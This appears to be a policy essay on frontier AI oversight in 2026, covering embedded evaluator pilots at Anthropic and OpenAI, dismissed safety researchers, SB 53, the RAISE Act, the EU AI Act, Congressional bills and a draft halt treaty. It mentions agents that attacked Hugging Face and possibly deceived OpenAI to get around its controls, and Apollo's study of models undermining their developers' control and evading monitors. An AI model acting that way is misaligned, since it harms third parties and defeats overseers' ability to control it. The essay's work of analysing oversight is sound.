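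The redactions matter because the unredacted evidence is weak. METR's main analysis of test scores put the acceleration at 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can't check the evidence that persuaded most of the team to settle near the middle, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

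Anthropic's reason has some merit, because a report from which every competitor could learn how to double its pace would make the race more dangerous. A second evaluator with the same access as METR could check METR's interpretation of the evidence without publishing any of it.

Another weakness is that the outside review can come late. Anthropic's policy is to send a Risk Report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, and to ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. Executives have already approved the report before the reviewers receive it, so the public might wait more than five weeks after the decision to read an independent opinion. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board sees the report, which would be a considerable improvement.

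### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation. In the announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Stanciuc points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

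Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic for its survival, which helps, but it earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so it has some reason not to frighten them. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators and protect their independence.

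In the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and temporary workspace. But Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access.

### The limits at OpenAI

Evaluators have less access at OpenAI than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

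Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most ambitious of the four projects. Six people will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. They will check whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in everyday internal use, and whether monitors would notice the reasoning behind it.

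Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it, such as that a monitor was switched off for a week, only if it finds independent evidence or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks, which are also weaker evidence than a formal confirmation. But if an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news might well keep quiet.

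The ban on Transluce publishing anything about internal models is more troubling, since some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that no customer could use. The board's Safety and Security Committee will at least receive Transluce's full report. This may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because the committee can halt a release and the report would give it a source of information other than management.

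Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's voluntary program but argues that it does not fulfill Altman's pledge. Both points seem right. The pilots could still become what Altman promised, and Transluce has agreed with OpenAI to attempt a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### The three dismissals

Critics were suspicious of these limits partly because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October for a "breach of trust" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the three had disclosed.

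The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two organizations investigating the Hugging Face attack, and said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with one of them, METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

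Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, even from a friendly evaluator, and someone can break a confidentiality rule with good intentions, but OpenAI's explanation is too vague to test. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they probably made the remaining staff more careful about what they tell evaluators, who can't ask for records of a problem they don't know exists.

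California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect them if they talk to a private evaluator such as METR.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute has technical skill that few private evaluators can match, but it has no legal power over releases. It tests models before release when developers let it, and publishes many of its results. It had only a brief first round of testing for Claude Fable 5. It published the results of its hardest network test of GPT-6 Astra in December, about three months after OpenAI released the model, so even a regulator with the power to refuse a release could not have used them in time.

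The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was also set up to work with developers by agreement. Government testers may have access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators usually lack. They can also be less open with the public, because a government may want to keep weaknesses in its defenses secret.

### What the law requires before a release

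Existing laws in California, New York and the European Union mostly require companies to produce documentation. Only the EU law gives a public authority explicit power to take a model off the market.

| Law | Duties to publish and report | Power to forbid | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it. Publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
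| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident and a new state office to oversee developers | None | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission of the most powerful models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

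SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Every three months, these companies must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which most release rules don't cover.

The law also makes companies' own promises partly enforceable. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirement for a framework, so it could be fined for releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeded acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and a company with a vague framework is less likely to be fined than one that made exact promises.

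SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a catastrophe counts if it kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face met neither condition, so it would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

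The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model when it goes on the market. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

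The Commission does not approve models in advance, but it can evaluate a model and, if it finds serious grounds for concern, demand changes or withdrawal. The possible fines give companies some reason to comply. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, whereas California's maximum fine is $1 million, about what the company takes in every half hour. Still, a European recall would not stop the company from using the model elsewhere or training the next one.

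### Proposals before the US Congress

The June order against Fable 5 showed that the US government can act within days even without a law on frontier AI. It also showed the drawback of acting without published criteria. Several other models could reproduce the demonstration that had alarmed officials, but the order applied only to Anthropic's.

Three proposals would give the government clearer powers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison published by Transformer in December 2026, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence. None of the four had become law by 4 December.

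| Proposal | Trigger | Power | Enforcement | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government considers a model dangerous | Block the model | The new regulator, alongside the states | It sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers can't tell what would satisfy the regulator |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer wants to release an advanced model | Approve or refuse the release | No release without approval | The regulator may lack the tests or staff to decide quickly |
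| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Development of frontier models | Block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm to third parties | Most of it would start only after 18 months |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence, or any of a list of "precursor" traits | Ban such systems and pause advanced development | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The precursor traits might cover existing models |

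Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can release a model unless the regulator stops it, so a slow or timid regulator lets everything through. The MONITOR Act instead requires the regulator to approve a model first, so a slow regulator delays every release, including tools that defenders need. The regulator also needs to have good tests ready, which is difficult. The AI Security Institute spent five months building its hardest network test, and it estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete was doubling in about that time.

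A rule triggered by release also takes effect late if a model is already dangerous while only its developer can use it. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would address this more directly by letting evaluators inside the company watch training. Unlike METR and Apollo, these evaluators would work for the government, so the company could not choose them or end their contract.

Its liability rule would make developers pay for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position would have a stronger claim, and developers would have a financial reason to contain their agents. But a developer can pay only as much as it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost far more.

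The limit on capability growth would be the hardest part to enforce. The regulator would need to measure the pace of progress, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how uncertain such a measurement is even with extensive access. A legal maximum of twice the normal pace would fall in the middle of that range, and a company could argue for years about which side it was on. The delay is another problem. At the growth rate the AI Security Institute measured early in 2026, models could complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long after 18 months:

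2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban building superintelligence, so nobody would have to judge how safe one is, but the bill still has to define the systems it bans. It also covers precursors, because a law that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late. *Reason* magazine objected in November that this would criminalize today's AI. Supporters could accept much of that objection, since the bill is meant to stop companies before they reach the dangerous stage, but a law that accidentally banned ordinary products would probably not last long.

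Casar has since made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This target is sensible because the process could lead to superintelligence faster than anyone could respond. But legislators would have to decide how much AI help to allow. METR roughly estimates that AI already accounts for about 80% of the recent speedup at Anthropic, where people still direct most of the research. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban.

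Anthropic's policy says that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Countries would then need to harmonize their standards so that developers didn't all move to the most lenient country.

### An international halt

A ban in one country would not bind developers elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition without saying how to enforce one. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join.

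The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the size at which California's law begins to apply. Inspectors would monitor smaller runs down to 10^22. Owners of more than 16 leading AI chips of the time, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in registered facilities. The small number makes sense if each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, because 16 of them would then take about five years to reach the limit:

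10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

A secret project with few chips would make slow progress. A larger one would need chips from a handful of manufacturers and a lot of electricity. Inspectors and intelligence agencies could look for signs of both.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. If they became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, after about four years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what had once taken 10^26. The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as computing power. This is its most controversial feature, because governments would have to police what scientists study and publish, and a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a data center.

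The other objection is that the United States and China may never agree to a treaty, or may sign one and cheat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* that needs no treaty. They expect countries to deter one another from racing for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing data centers. A foreign government could then stop a company whose own government would not restrain it. But it would have to judge from the outside how close the project was to superintelligence, and a mistake could start a war.
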